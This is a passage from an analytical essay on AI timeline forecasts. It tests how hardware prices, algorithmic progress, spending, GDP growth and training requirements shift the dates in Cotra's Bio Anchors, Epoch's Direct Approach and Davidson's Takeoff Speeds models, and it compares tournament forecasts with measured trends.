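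How much growth matters also depends on where the evolution anchor lies. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews criticisms of this anchor and compares estimates that differ by many orders of magnitude. One method converts the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun into FLOP. Ege Erdil assumed that every computation used the least energy that physics allows, which gives 1e45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt got 6e40 FLOP by assuming the energy efficiency of a human brain, and 2e40 FLOP by assuming that of a human body.

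With a requirement of 2e40 FLOP, GDP growth again has little effect on the date. Effective compute reaches the requirement in 2074 at 2% growth and in 2070 at 5%. With a requirement of 1e45 FLOP, the dates are 2562 and 2243, more than three centuries apart. To meet that requirement by the end of this century, GDP would have to grow by about 15% a year from 2025 onwards.

The late dates also depend on the hardware limit, which is one of the least certain numbers in the model. Epoch AI pointed out that the model ignores possible new kinds of hardware, such as optical computing, which calculates with light. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, Cotra said she would bet on FLOP per dollar eventually passing the limit, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. If the limit were 1e26 FLOP per dollar instead of 1e24, hardware would keep improving until about 2095. Growth of 2% rather than 3% would then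 delay the evolution anchor's median date by less than two years, instead of 19.

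## Which other assumptions move the date more?

Hardware prices, algorithmic progress and the training requirement can each move the baseline date much further than GDP growth or the spending share. If the price of computation halves every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5, the date moves from 2052 to 2056. If algorithms improve threefold a year, which is about the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2020, it moves to 2037. The training requirement has the largest effect because it is the most uncertain. Each order of magnitude moves the date by only about four years, but the plausible values span more than 20 orders of magnitude.

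### Hardware prices

Once spending is at its ceiling, effective compute grows by 0.254 orders of magnitude a year, of which cheaper hardware provides 0.120. If hardware prices took 3.5 years to halve, the hardware part would fall to 0.086 and the total to 0.219. Hardware, algorithms and GDP growth together would then take 31.1 years instead of 26.9 to supply the same 6.82 orders of magnitude, a delay of 4.2 years. With a halving time of 4.1 years, the delay would be 6.1 years. If the economy stopped growing after 2025, the delay would be only 1.4 years.

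Cotra gave three reasons for choosing a halving time of 2.5 years, which Matthew Barnett quotes in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. She thought the slow progress from 2008 to 2018 was more informative than older data, and probably a sign of diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the faster trend before it had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change of hardware technology, so she did not want to extend ten slow years over several decades. A technical adviser had also told her that Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, was far more powerful than the V100 it replaced, which fitted a halving time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5.

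Barnett found the second reason weak and the third weaker still. He expected prices to keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly as chips approached physical limits. The research organisation Median Group estimated that the halving time had been about 3.5 years over the decade before he wrote. Barnett attributed the slowdown mainly to the end of Dennard scaling, the pattern in which smaller transistors used proportionally less power, which let manufacturers make chips faster without overheating them. The growth of the world's fastest supercomputers had slowed as well. He thought there was a 20% chance of a robust return to faster progress lasting 50 years, and so about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic.

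In the worked example, using Barnett's range of three to four years delays the date by 2.3 to 5.8 years. He added that slow hardware might also hold back other inputs, potentially including algorithms. If hardware and algorithms both had halving times of 3.5 years, the delay would be ten years.

So far the prices of AI chips have stayed closer to Cotra's assumption than to Barnett's. The hardware trend in Epoch AI's study of training costs matches her halving time of 2.5 years. Epoch AI's 2023 estimate for the best chips alone was 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, or a halving time of three years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which uses data up to 2025, also concludes that Cotra's price assumption was close. This is evidence against Barnett's forecast for the near term, but much weaker evidence about the 2040s, when the baseline still relies on steady hardware progress.

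A commenter on Barnett's post suggested that the price of computation for large training runs, which is the price AI developers care about, can fall faster than the price of computing in general. The commenter cited specialised chips, better networking and less precise arithmetic, and expected such gains to last for perhaps ten years. If prices halve every 2.5 years until 2035 and every 4.1 years afterwards, the date moves by 3.8 years, compared with 6.1 years if the slowdown begins in 2025.

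Stacking transistors in many layers could bring later gains, but another commenter, who works in a related industry, doubted that it would help much. Each extra layer needs more passes through the manufacturing machines, so a factory makes fewer chips, and every pass can ruin the chip. If 1% of passes cause a fatal fault, a chip has a 90% chance of surviving ten passes and a 37% chance of surviving a hundred.

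The price of compute in 2025 matters as well as how fast it falls. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4e17 FLOP. Epoch AI's 2023 estimate for the best chip was 4.2e18, which would rise to about 6e18 by 2025 on Epoch's trend. That figure appears to assume that the chip always runs at its peak speed. At 35% of the peak, a dollar would buy about 2e18 FLOP, five times Cotra's figure, which would bring the baseline date forward by 2.8 years. A halving time of three years would on its own delay the date by 2.3 years, but with both changes the date is about nine months earlier than the baseline.

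### Algorithmic progress

Cotra relied mainly on the 2020 study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They rebuilt six classifiers from 2012 to 2019 that were among the best of their time. They trained each one until it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, and recorded how much computation this took. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, and the trend across all six gave the halving time of 16 months.

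Two other results gave similar or slower rates. Commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved its running time on fixed hardware about every 13 months over 21 years. Katja Grace's 2013 study of six areas of computing, which Cotra knew second-hand through a colleague, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then lengthened these figures, partly because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark. She also thought that a transformative model might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and the control of movement, so an advance in one would not halve the computation needed for the whole model. She settled on 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor, three years for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and two years for the others. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of the adjustment.

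Later measurements suggest that she adjusted in the wrong direction. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found in 2022 that the computation needed for image classification had been halving every nine months. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a threefold yearly improvement for frontier AI, which means a halving time of under eight months. The threefold figure comes from John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data in 2025 to check the assumptions in Davidson's model. Alexander's explanation is that measured progress depends strongly on task difficulty. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the easier improvements. Frontier tasks still left a lot of room for improvement.

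The table shows how these rates change the baseline. The last column keeps Cotra's limit of four orders of magnitude on algorithmic progress for the long-horizon anchor.

| Halving time for algorithms | Improvement per year | Date without a limit | Date with a limit of four orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 1.2-fold | 2056 | 2056 |
| 2.5 years (baseline) | 1.3-fold | 2052 | 2052 |
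| 2 years | 1.4-fold | 2049 | 2049 |
| 16 months | 1.7-fold | 2044 | 2046 |
| 9 months | 2.5-fold | 2039 | 2046 |
| 7.6 months | 3-fold | 2037 | 2046 |

With threefold annual algorithmic progress, effective compute grows by 0.75 orders of magnitude a year while spending is still rising, and covers the 9.2 orders of magnitude in 12.3 years. The largest training run in 2037 costs about $70 billion, well below the spending ceiling of about $345 billion. GDP growth therefore has no effect on the date, and the spending share would matter only if it were below about 0.2%. Neither input affects the baseline date if the algorithmic halving time is shorter than about 14 months.

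But this conclusion depends on removing Cotra's limit. To reach the requirement in 2037, algorithms have to improve by 5.9 orders of magnitude after 2025. If improvement stops at four orders of magnitude, spending reaches its ceiling before effective compute reaches the requirement, and the date is 2046 for each of the three fastest rates in the table. GDP growth and the share then matter more than in the baseline. Growth of 2% adds 0.7 years, and halving the share adds 2.3 years.

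Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress look too low. Threefold progress each year from 2020 to 2025 would make a 243-fold gain, or 2.4 orders of magnitude. For the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, Cotra allowed only about two orders of magnitude by 2100. The comparison isn't exact, because her limits apply to the compute needed to train a transformative model, which nobody can measure yet. Still, it is hard to see why progress on such a model should stop so soon when progress on existing models has not.

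Faster algorithmic progress also makes the other inputs less important. At threefold progress, with no limit, a hardware halving time of 3.5 years delays the date by seven months instead of 4.2 years. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model largely restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Cotra's own figures support much of this objection. If hardware stopped improving in 2025, the baseline date would be 2076 even if algorithms never reached a limit. But with threefold algorithmic progress and no further hardware progress, it would be about 2040.

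### What counts as algorithmic progress

Some of the gains that forecasters attribute to algorithms come from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effects of data and algorithms. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a language model and a public collection of text. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 1e19 FLOP, newer data reduced the computation needed 12-fold, and newer model designs reduced it 3.7-fold.

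If those two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the baseline date would be 2042, a few months before spending reached the ceiling. The rate is well below threefold, but the experiments used a budget of only 1e19 FLOP, ten thousand times smaller than GPT-3's.

Many algorithmic improvements work better in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a design saves 10% of the computation at 1e20 FLOP but makes a run four times as efficient at 1e25 FLOP. Small experiments would then underestimate progress at the frontier.

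It would also mean that algorithmic progress depends on spending, whereas the worked example treats the two as independent. Suppose that half of the measured threefold progress happened only because training runs were growing 3.6-fold a year. Each tenfold increase in physical computation would then add 0.43 orders of magnitude of algorithmic gain. Doubling the spending share would raise effective compute by 0.43 orders of magnitude instead of 0.30, and a ceiling on spending would also slow algorithmic progress. The size of this effect is unknown, but it makes the spending share more important than the worked example suggests.

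A constant halving time also leaves out sudden breakthroughs. Cotra distinguished steady improvement from a breakthrough that makes an impossibly expensive model feasible. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that a change of method would make her whole calculation obsolete. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds no such change by early 2026. The closest was a jump around 2024, when developers began to let models use much more computation while answering a question. The training side of Cotra's model does not account for that kind of gain.

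### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

New data in November 2026 suggested that progress might have become even faster. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. He proposed that AI developers use this measure as a common basis for safety limits.

The measure is log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. A researcher gives the model some text and looks up the probability the model assigned to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens, so better predictions give a lower loss.

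OpenAI released figures for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR, the AI evaluation organisation where Cotra now works. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means the probability that a model typically gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the speed-up could be anywhere from fourfold to tenfold, depending on how one fits the lines.

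Such an acceleration is surprising because, under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. If effective compute grows steadily, the loss should therefore fall more and more slowly. If the same scaling law applied throughout, a sevenfold faster fall would mean effective compute was growing by at least seven times as many orders of magnitude a year.

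Putting that factor of seven into the model as algorithmic progress would be a mistake. OpenAI plotted the loss against dates, and Raschka wanted to see it against training FLOP. Without that second plot, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from larger training runs, which the model already counts under spending.

The slow period before 2026 may also have been the exception. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then steady improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. This explanation seems the most natural. Over the whole record, the loss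 fell by between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate. That average is probably a better guide to the long-run trend than the line for either period.

Anthropic's figures fit this reading. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes the company's loss curve. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

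Part of the pattern could come from the measurement. OpenAI's test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so this change could have hidden real progress in the years when the loss looked flat, unless OpenAI corrected for it.

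Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes recent models capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Kaplan points out that this has produced large gains in capability with almost no change in loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that scores on a broad capability index rose 52% as fast among open-weight models with the same pretraining loss as they did for the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. Capability indices from Epoch AI and METR also show no break in early 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss.

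The new data therefore make Cotra's halving times of 2 to 3.5 years look even less plausible, but they do not establish a new rate to replace threefold a year. Even if algorithms improved threefold in 2025 and tenfold in every year after that, the baseline date would move only from 2037 to late 2032.

### The training requirement

According to Barnett, Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement gives a non-negligible probability to everything from 1e24 to 1e50 FLOP. No other input is nearly as uncertain. A large error in the hardware halving time, such as two years, moves the baseline by about as much as an error of 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude in the compute requirement.

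Responding to Hadshar's comparison of inputs, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, called Cotra's distribution by far the most important input and the most subjective. When he replaced it with one he found reasonable and kept all her other numbers, the median came out at about 2030. He added that a distribution more extreme than Cotra's could push the date as far into the future as one liked.

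In the worked example, the baseline inputs give about 4e28 FLOP of effective compute in 2030. For the forecast date to be 2030, the requirement would have to be about seven orders of magnitude below the baseline's 6e35 FLOP. That is close to the median of the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave a weight of 5%. Kokotajlo was therefore rejecting most of her biological comparisons, and refining the other inputs could not settle the disagreement.

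Hadshar agreed that the requirement was more subjective and mattered more, but replied that the importance of the other inputs depends on which distribution one accepts. For Kokotajlo they made almost no difference, but for someone who accepted Cotra's distribution, replacing Cotra's hardware, spending and algorithm inputs with those from the forecasting tournament moved the median from about 2050 to about 2090.

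Both are right, as changing a single input shows. If spending doubles every 8.4 years, as the tournament's forecasts implied, the date moves from 2030 to 2032 with a requirement of 4e28 FLOP, and by 6.4 years with the baseline requirement. The shift is smaller with the lower requirement because a difference in growth rates has less time to build up.

One participant in the exchange thought that the tournament's inputs would still delay Kokotajlo's date notably, because they assume spending hardly increases. The participant added that the tournament's forecasters would probably have predicted higher spending if they had shared his view of the requirement. That seems likely, since companies invest more in a goal that looks close. So a forecaster who lowers the requirement should usually also raise the spending path, instead of combining one person's requirement with another's spending forecast.

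Some evidence about the requirement has slowly emerged. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. By early 2026, models could do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander concludes that this rules out the anchor based on a horizon of seconds. He also doubts that the horizon needs to be years, because people can divide most long projects into shorter tasks. This leaves the middle of Cotra's range, a horizon of hours to days. He notes that keeping only that anchor hardly changes her forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out.

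This argument mixes two kinds of horizon. Cotra's is the wait for feedback during training, while METR's is the length of task the finished model can complete. Language models get feedback on every token in pretraining, yet after further training they can complete tasks that take people hours. If short feedback can produce long-range abilities, the compute requirement may be much lower than Cotra's medium and long horizons imply. In her formula, a horizon a thousand times shorter lowers the requirement by three orders of magnitude, which brings the date forward by about 12 years in the baseline while spending is at the ceiling.

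The requirement also determines how much GDP growth and the spending share matter. The table shows the date for four requirements and how many years each change would delay it, using the baseline rates and the limit of four orders of magnitude on algorithmic progress.

| Orders of magnitude above the 2025 level | Requirement, FLOP | Date | GDP growth of 2% | Spending share of 0.5% | Spending share of 0.1% | Hardware halving time of 3.5 years |
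|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4e31 | 2038 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 4e33 | 2043 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 4e35 | 2051 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 12 | 4e38 | 2067 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 14.7 |

In the first row, spending reaches a ceiling of 0.1% of GDP in 2035 but has not reached the higher ceilings by 2038.

The effect of the share stays constant from seven to nine orders of magnitude, while the effect of GDP growth rises slowly with time. In both rows, the hardware assumption moves the date more than halving the share does.

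The delays in the last row are much larger because algorithms reach their limit in 2058, nine years before the forecast date. From then on, hardware provides about nine-tenths of the growth in effective compute, and a slower fall in prices delays the date by almost 15 years. If algorithms had no limit, the date in that row would be 2063. GDP growth of 2% would then add 0.6 years and a spending share of 0.5% would add 1.2 years, about the same as in the baseline.

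## What happened when the inputs were replaced?

Replacing the inputs made one forecast later and another earlier. Using forecasts from a 2022 tournament moves the Bio Anchors median from about 2050 to about 2090. Using measured trends and a lower requirement moves full automation in Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model from 2040 to about 2030. GDP growth stayed at 3% in both cases, so the shifts come entirely from other assumptions.

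### Tournament forecasts in Bio Anchors

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects related to existential risk, such as AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and climate change. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and could revise their forecasts until 31 October. Three of the questions matched inputs to Cotra's model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of them:

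- How much will the computation for the largest AI experiment cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050?
- What will be the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing power on a widely used processor in those years?
- How much less computation will it take to train an image classifier to AlexNet's accuracy by the end of 2024 and 2030?

Hadshar used the median answers for 2024 as starting values and inferred the growth rates from the change between 2024 and the last year in each question. She then put these numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet. Nobody had asked the forecasters about the training requirement, the spending share or GDP growth, so she kept Cotra's values for those.

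| | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters' median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4e17 | 7e17 | 1.5e18 | 3.6e17 |
| Hardware halving time, years | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Doubling time of that cost, years | 2 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Algorithmic halving time, years | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
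| Spending share | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| GDP growth | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| **Result:** probability by 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| Probability by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| Probability by 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| Median date | about 2050 | about 2090 | about 2065 | after 2100 |

The last two columns come from the ranges that forecasters gave around their central answers. The most aggressive column combines very cheap hardware, very high spending and very fast algorithmic progress, each at a level that the typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance of being exceeded. Hadshar treats the two columns as roughly a 90% confidence interval. But unless the three inputs are perfectly correlated, they are less likely to all be extreme than any one of them is, so the range from 2065 to after 2100 is probably wider than a 90% interval.

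The experts' inputs gave similar results, except that their most aggressive inputs produced a 51% probability of transformative AI by 2050. This was the only case in which tournament inputs gave a higher figure than Cotra's own. Only 14 to 21 experts answered these questions, and just five or six of them specialised in AI.

### Why the median moved by 40 years

The worked example gives nearly the same shift. With the superforecasters' median inputs, $35 million buys about 2.5e25 FLOP in 2025, which is 1.2 orders of magnitude less than in the baseline. This widens the gap to the requirement from 9.2 orders of magnitude to 10.4. Algorithmic progress closes four of these by 2046, when it reaches the long-horizon anchor's limit. Improvements in hardware and growth in spending have to close the other 6.4 at a combined 0.109 orders of magnitude a year, which takes until about 2084. With the medium-horizon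 anchor's limit of three, the date is about 2093, so Hadshar's 2090 lies between the two.

The example also gives 2061 to 2067 for the most aggressive inputs and a date after 2130 for the most conservative, again close to her results. It can therefore show which inputs changed the forecast. The third column of the table below changes one baseline input to the tournament's median. The last column starts from the full set of tournament inputs, which gives 2084, and changes one back to its baseline value.

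| Input | Change | Date if only this input changes | Date if every input except this one changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4e17 to 7e17 | 2051 | 2086 |
| Hardware halving time | 2.5 to 4.1 years | 2058 | 2066 |
| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | $1 billion to $35 million | 2052 | 2070 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2 to 8.4 years | 2058 | 2055 |
| Algorithmic halving time | 2.5 to 1.6 years | 2046 | 2084 |

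Changing only the doubling time of spending to the tournament's value delays the baseline forecast by about six years. But restoring its original value while keeping all the other tournament inputs removes 29 of the 32 years of delay. This agrees with Hadshar's finding that growth in spending contributed most to the difference, followed by the hardware halving time.

The two columns differ so much because the effect of one input depends on how fast the others grow. In the baseline, an extra order of magnitude takes about four years once spending reaches its ceiling. With the tournament's inputs, it takes about nine years after algorithms reach their limit. Low starting spending makes almost no difference if spending doubles every two years, because it catches up before the forecast date. If spending doubles every 8.4 years, the same low start delays the forecast date by 13 years.

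Hadshar multiplied the forecasters' halving time for image classifiers by 1.7 to get 2.72 years, much as Cotra had lengthened her own figures, and found that the results hardly changed. The last row explains why. In the worked example, algorithms reach their limit long before the 2080s with either halving time, so the date is the same.

GDP growth and the spending share have no effect here. The largest training run in 2084 would cost about $4.4 billion, while 1% of GDP would be almost $1.4 trillion. Spending grows so slowly that no plausible answer would have changed the 2090 result much, even if the tournament had asked about both inputs.

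### The same forecasts in the Direct Approach

The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar repeated the exercise a month later with Epoch AI's model. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced three inputs and kept Epoch AI's defaults for the rest, including the requirement and the hardware trend.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
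| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| **Result:** median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Epoch AI's ranges are 80% intervals, while the tournament's ranges go from the typical forecaster's 5th percentile to the 95th. The ranges for spending growth don't overlap. For algorithms, the comparison gives Epoch AI's range as 0.21 to 0.65 in one place and 0.35 to 0.75 in another. The superforecasters' range is below both, and the experts' range overlaps slightly with the 0.21 to 0.65 range.

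Growth in spending was again the largest driver, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Both exercises used the same tournament forecasts, but the effect of algorithms differed. A halving time of 1.6 years is faster than Cotra had assumed, so it brought the date forward in her model. It is much slower than the historical trend that Epoch AI extrapolated, so it pushed the date back in Epoch's model.

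Replacing the inputs affects the timing of transformative AI more than its eventual probability. The superforecasters' inputs lower the probability of transformative AI by 32 percentage points for 2050, but by only 14 points for 2100. Much of the remaining uncertainty about 2100 is about the requirement, which is the same in both versions.

These results are averages of five runs, because the model draws new random values each time. Three of about 50 runs gave medians after 2100, and the Forecasting Research Institute excluded them as a probable software fault after consulting Epoch AI. Epoch AI presents its defaults as an extrapolation of trends, not as its staff's considered forecast.

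### How the tournament's inputs have fared

Several inputs were out of date almost immediately. Epoch AI later estimated that training GPT-4 cost $43 million to $50 million in 2022, so the superforecasters' figure of $35 million for 2024 was already too low when they submitted it. By July 2023, the best chips delivered more FLOP per dollar than the tournament's most aggressive figure for 2024. Measured algorithmic progress was about twice as fast as the superforecasters expected.

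The forecast for 2050 has failed too. The median inputs imply that the largest training run in 2050 will cost about $300 million, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 looks too high, and she had become less confident in it after technology shares fell in 2022. However, her forecast was off by a factor of two or three, compared with more than ten for the tournament's.

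The teams had reasons for expecting spending to grow slowly. Training costs had seemed stuck at about $10 million for several years, Meta and Google were cutting costs, and training text was running short. One team expected that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind. Another calculated that the earlier trend would have taken spending to $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than any company's entire budget. This means the earlier trend had to slow down, but not that growth would fall to 9% a year.

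Part of the gap in hardware prices comes from the wording of the tournament question, which was about a chip's retail price. Hadshar notes that large companies pay a third to a half of that. Cotra had also raised her figure to 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar in 2022, because newer chips were faster, large buyers got discounts and developers were using about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Some forecasters had used old data and predicted future prices above what chips already cost.

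The same people underestimated AI progress on questions that have since been resolved. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI experts had given 24.6%. For the gold-medal result at the Olympiad in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

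Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about every technology. Across all subjects, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. This result supports Epoch AI's method for forecasts a few years ahead, but it is much weaker evidence for forecasts of 2050.

An earlier experiment found a similar pattern. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, and both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. The superforecasters' spending and algorithm forecasts therefore deserve little weight as inputs today, and the 2090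 median is useful mainly as a test of the model.

In a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' own probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, but their inputs give about 35% in Bio Anchors and 53% in the Direct Approach. They presumably rejected other parts of both models, most likely including the estimates of how much compute is needed to train transformative AI.

The survey defined transformative AI as growth in world output of more than 15% in a year, and the forecasts depend heavily on this definition. The same superforecasters gave a 13% chance that by 2070 there would be AI that can cheaply replace human labour or has a comparable effect. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060. Their answers also conflict. They gave growth above 15% a 3% chance by 2100, which is lower than the chance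 they gave it by 2070.

### Measured trends in the Takeoff Speeds model

John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model replaced forecasts with measurements. It used Epoch AI's findings that the physical compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms were improving threefold a year. Together, these trends raise effective compute about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original model.

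The update also lowered the requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. The new figure starts from the leading models of late 2024, which had about 1e27 FLOP of effective compute. The update assumed these models could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to full automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so going from 2.5% takes slightly more than five.

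| Version of the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The headline date of 2030 is later than late 2028 because it is an average of several scenarios. The central scenario gives 2027 or 2028, an aggressive one 2026 and a conservative one 2035. These scenarios come from a separate calculation, which also assumes that spending growth will slow in the central and conservative cases.

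The evidence for faster growth is better than the evidence for the 2.5% figure. Epoch AI measured the growth in computation. The threefold rate for algorithms is less certain, but several kinds of data support fast progress. The 2.5% figure is a judgement. In one of METR's tests, models from late 2024 did about as well as human researchers who had four hours for the same tasks, but nobody knows how to convert such a score into a percentage of all research tasks. Although the 2.5% figure is less certain, it moves the date further, by eight years on its own compared with five to six for faster growth.

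The forecast date depends on how many orders of magnitude effective compute gains each year. The new growth rate, 12-fold a year, is 1.08 orders of magnitude, and the old rate, 2.5-fold, is 0.40, so effective compute grows 2.7 times as fast on this scale. The update describes the new rate as five times faster, which overstates the effect on the date. The faster growth also doesn't last, because the model caps training at 10% of all computing hardware. In the original version, growth in physical computation fell to about 25% a year after the cap took effect around 2029. The cap works much like a spending ceiling, and it probably explains why such a large increase in growth brings the date forward by less than six years.

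In the original model, GDP growth of 3% supplied about 3% of the yearly growth, measured in orders of magnitude. With the new rates, it supplies about 1%. Faster growth in investment also makes little difference. If spending on chips, as a share of world output, grows by 40% a year instead of 19% after investors recognise AI's potential, full automation arrives only about four months earlier in the update's central scenario.

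### Alexander's comparison

Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, draws on Crox's update but gives slightly different figures. It reports that Cotra and Davidson expected yearly growth of 3.6-fold and that measured growth was 10.7-fold, compared with 12-fold in the update. Both measured figures include threefold algorithmic progress, but the retrospective has physical computation growing 3.6-fold a year, while the update has it growing four- to fivefold.

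The expected figures, 3.6-fold and 2.5-fold, are further apart. Both include algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, so the difference must come from physical computation, which grows about 2.8-fold a year in the first and 1.9-fold in the second. In the original settings of Takeoff Speeds, world output grows by 3% a year, the share of output spent on chips by 19%, and the fraction of chips used for training by 55%, which multiply to give the 1.9-fold growth.

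The higher number probably describes the years before 2025, when Cotra expected spending to grow fastest. She thought a training run costing at least $80 million was likely by the end of 2021 and assumed a $1 billion run in 2025, so spending would roughly double every year. Combined with her hardware trend and 30% annual algorithmic progress, this would make effective compute grow about 3.4-fold a year, close to Alexander's figure. After 2025, she assumed spending would double only every two years, which lowers the growth in effective compute to about 2.5-fold a year.

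This difference affects how much of the error each input explains. Alexander concludes that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices and badly wrong on algorithms. If they expected 3.6-fold growth, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. If they expected 2.5-fold growth and the truth was 12-fold, algorithms account for about half and physical computation for the rest. Part of the error in physical computation comes from longer training runs, which neither forecaster had included. Algorithms were the largest error in both cases, but correcting them alone would have fixed less of the post-2025 forecast than Alexander suggests.

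Alexander also reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. That is the headline date of Crox's update, and it depends on both the measured trends and the lower requirement. With faster growth alone, the model gave late 2034, so the measured trends account for only about half of the ten-year shift.

The spending ceiling also affects the forecast when measured rates are used. Suppose that in the worked example spending grows 2.5-fold a year, as the update estimates, and algorithms improve threefold a year without a limit. Spending then reaches 1% of GDP in 2031, and effective compute reaches the requirement in 2036. GDP growth of 2% instead of 3% delays the 2036 date by about a month. Halving the spending share delays it by six months, and lowering the share to 0.1% delays it by 1.6 years. With the tournament's inputs, the same example gave 2084, which is 48 years later,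 and neither GDP growth nor the spending share had any effect on the date.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

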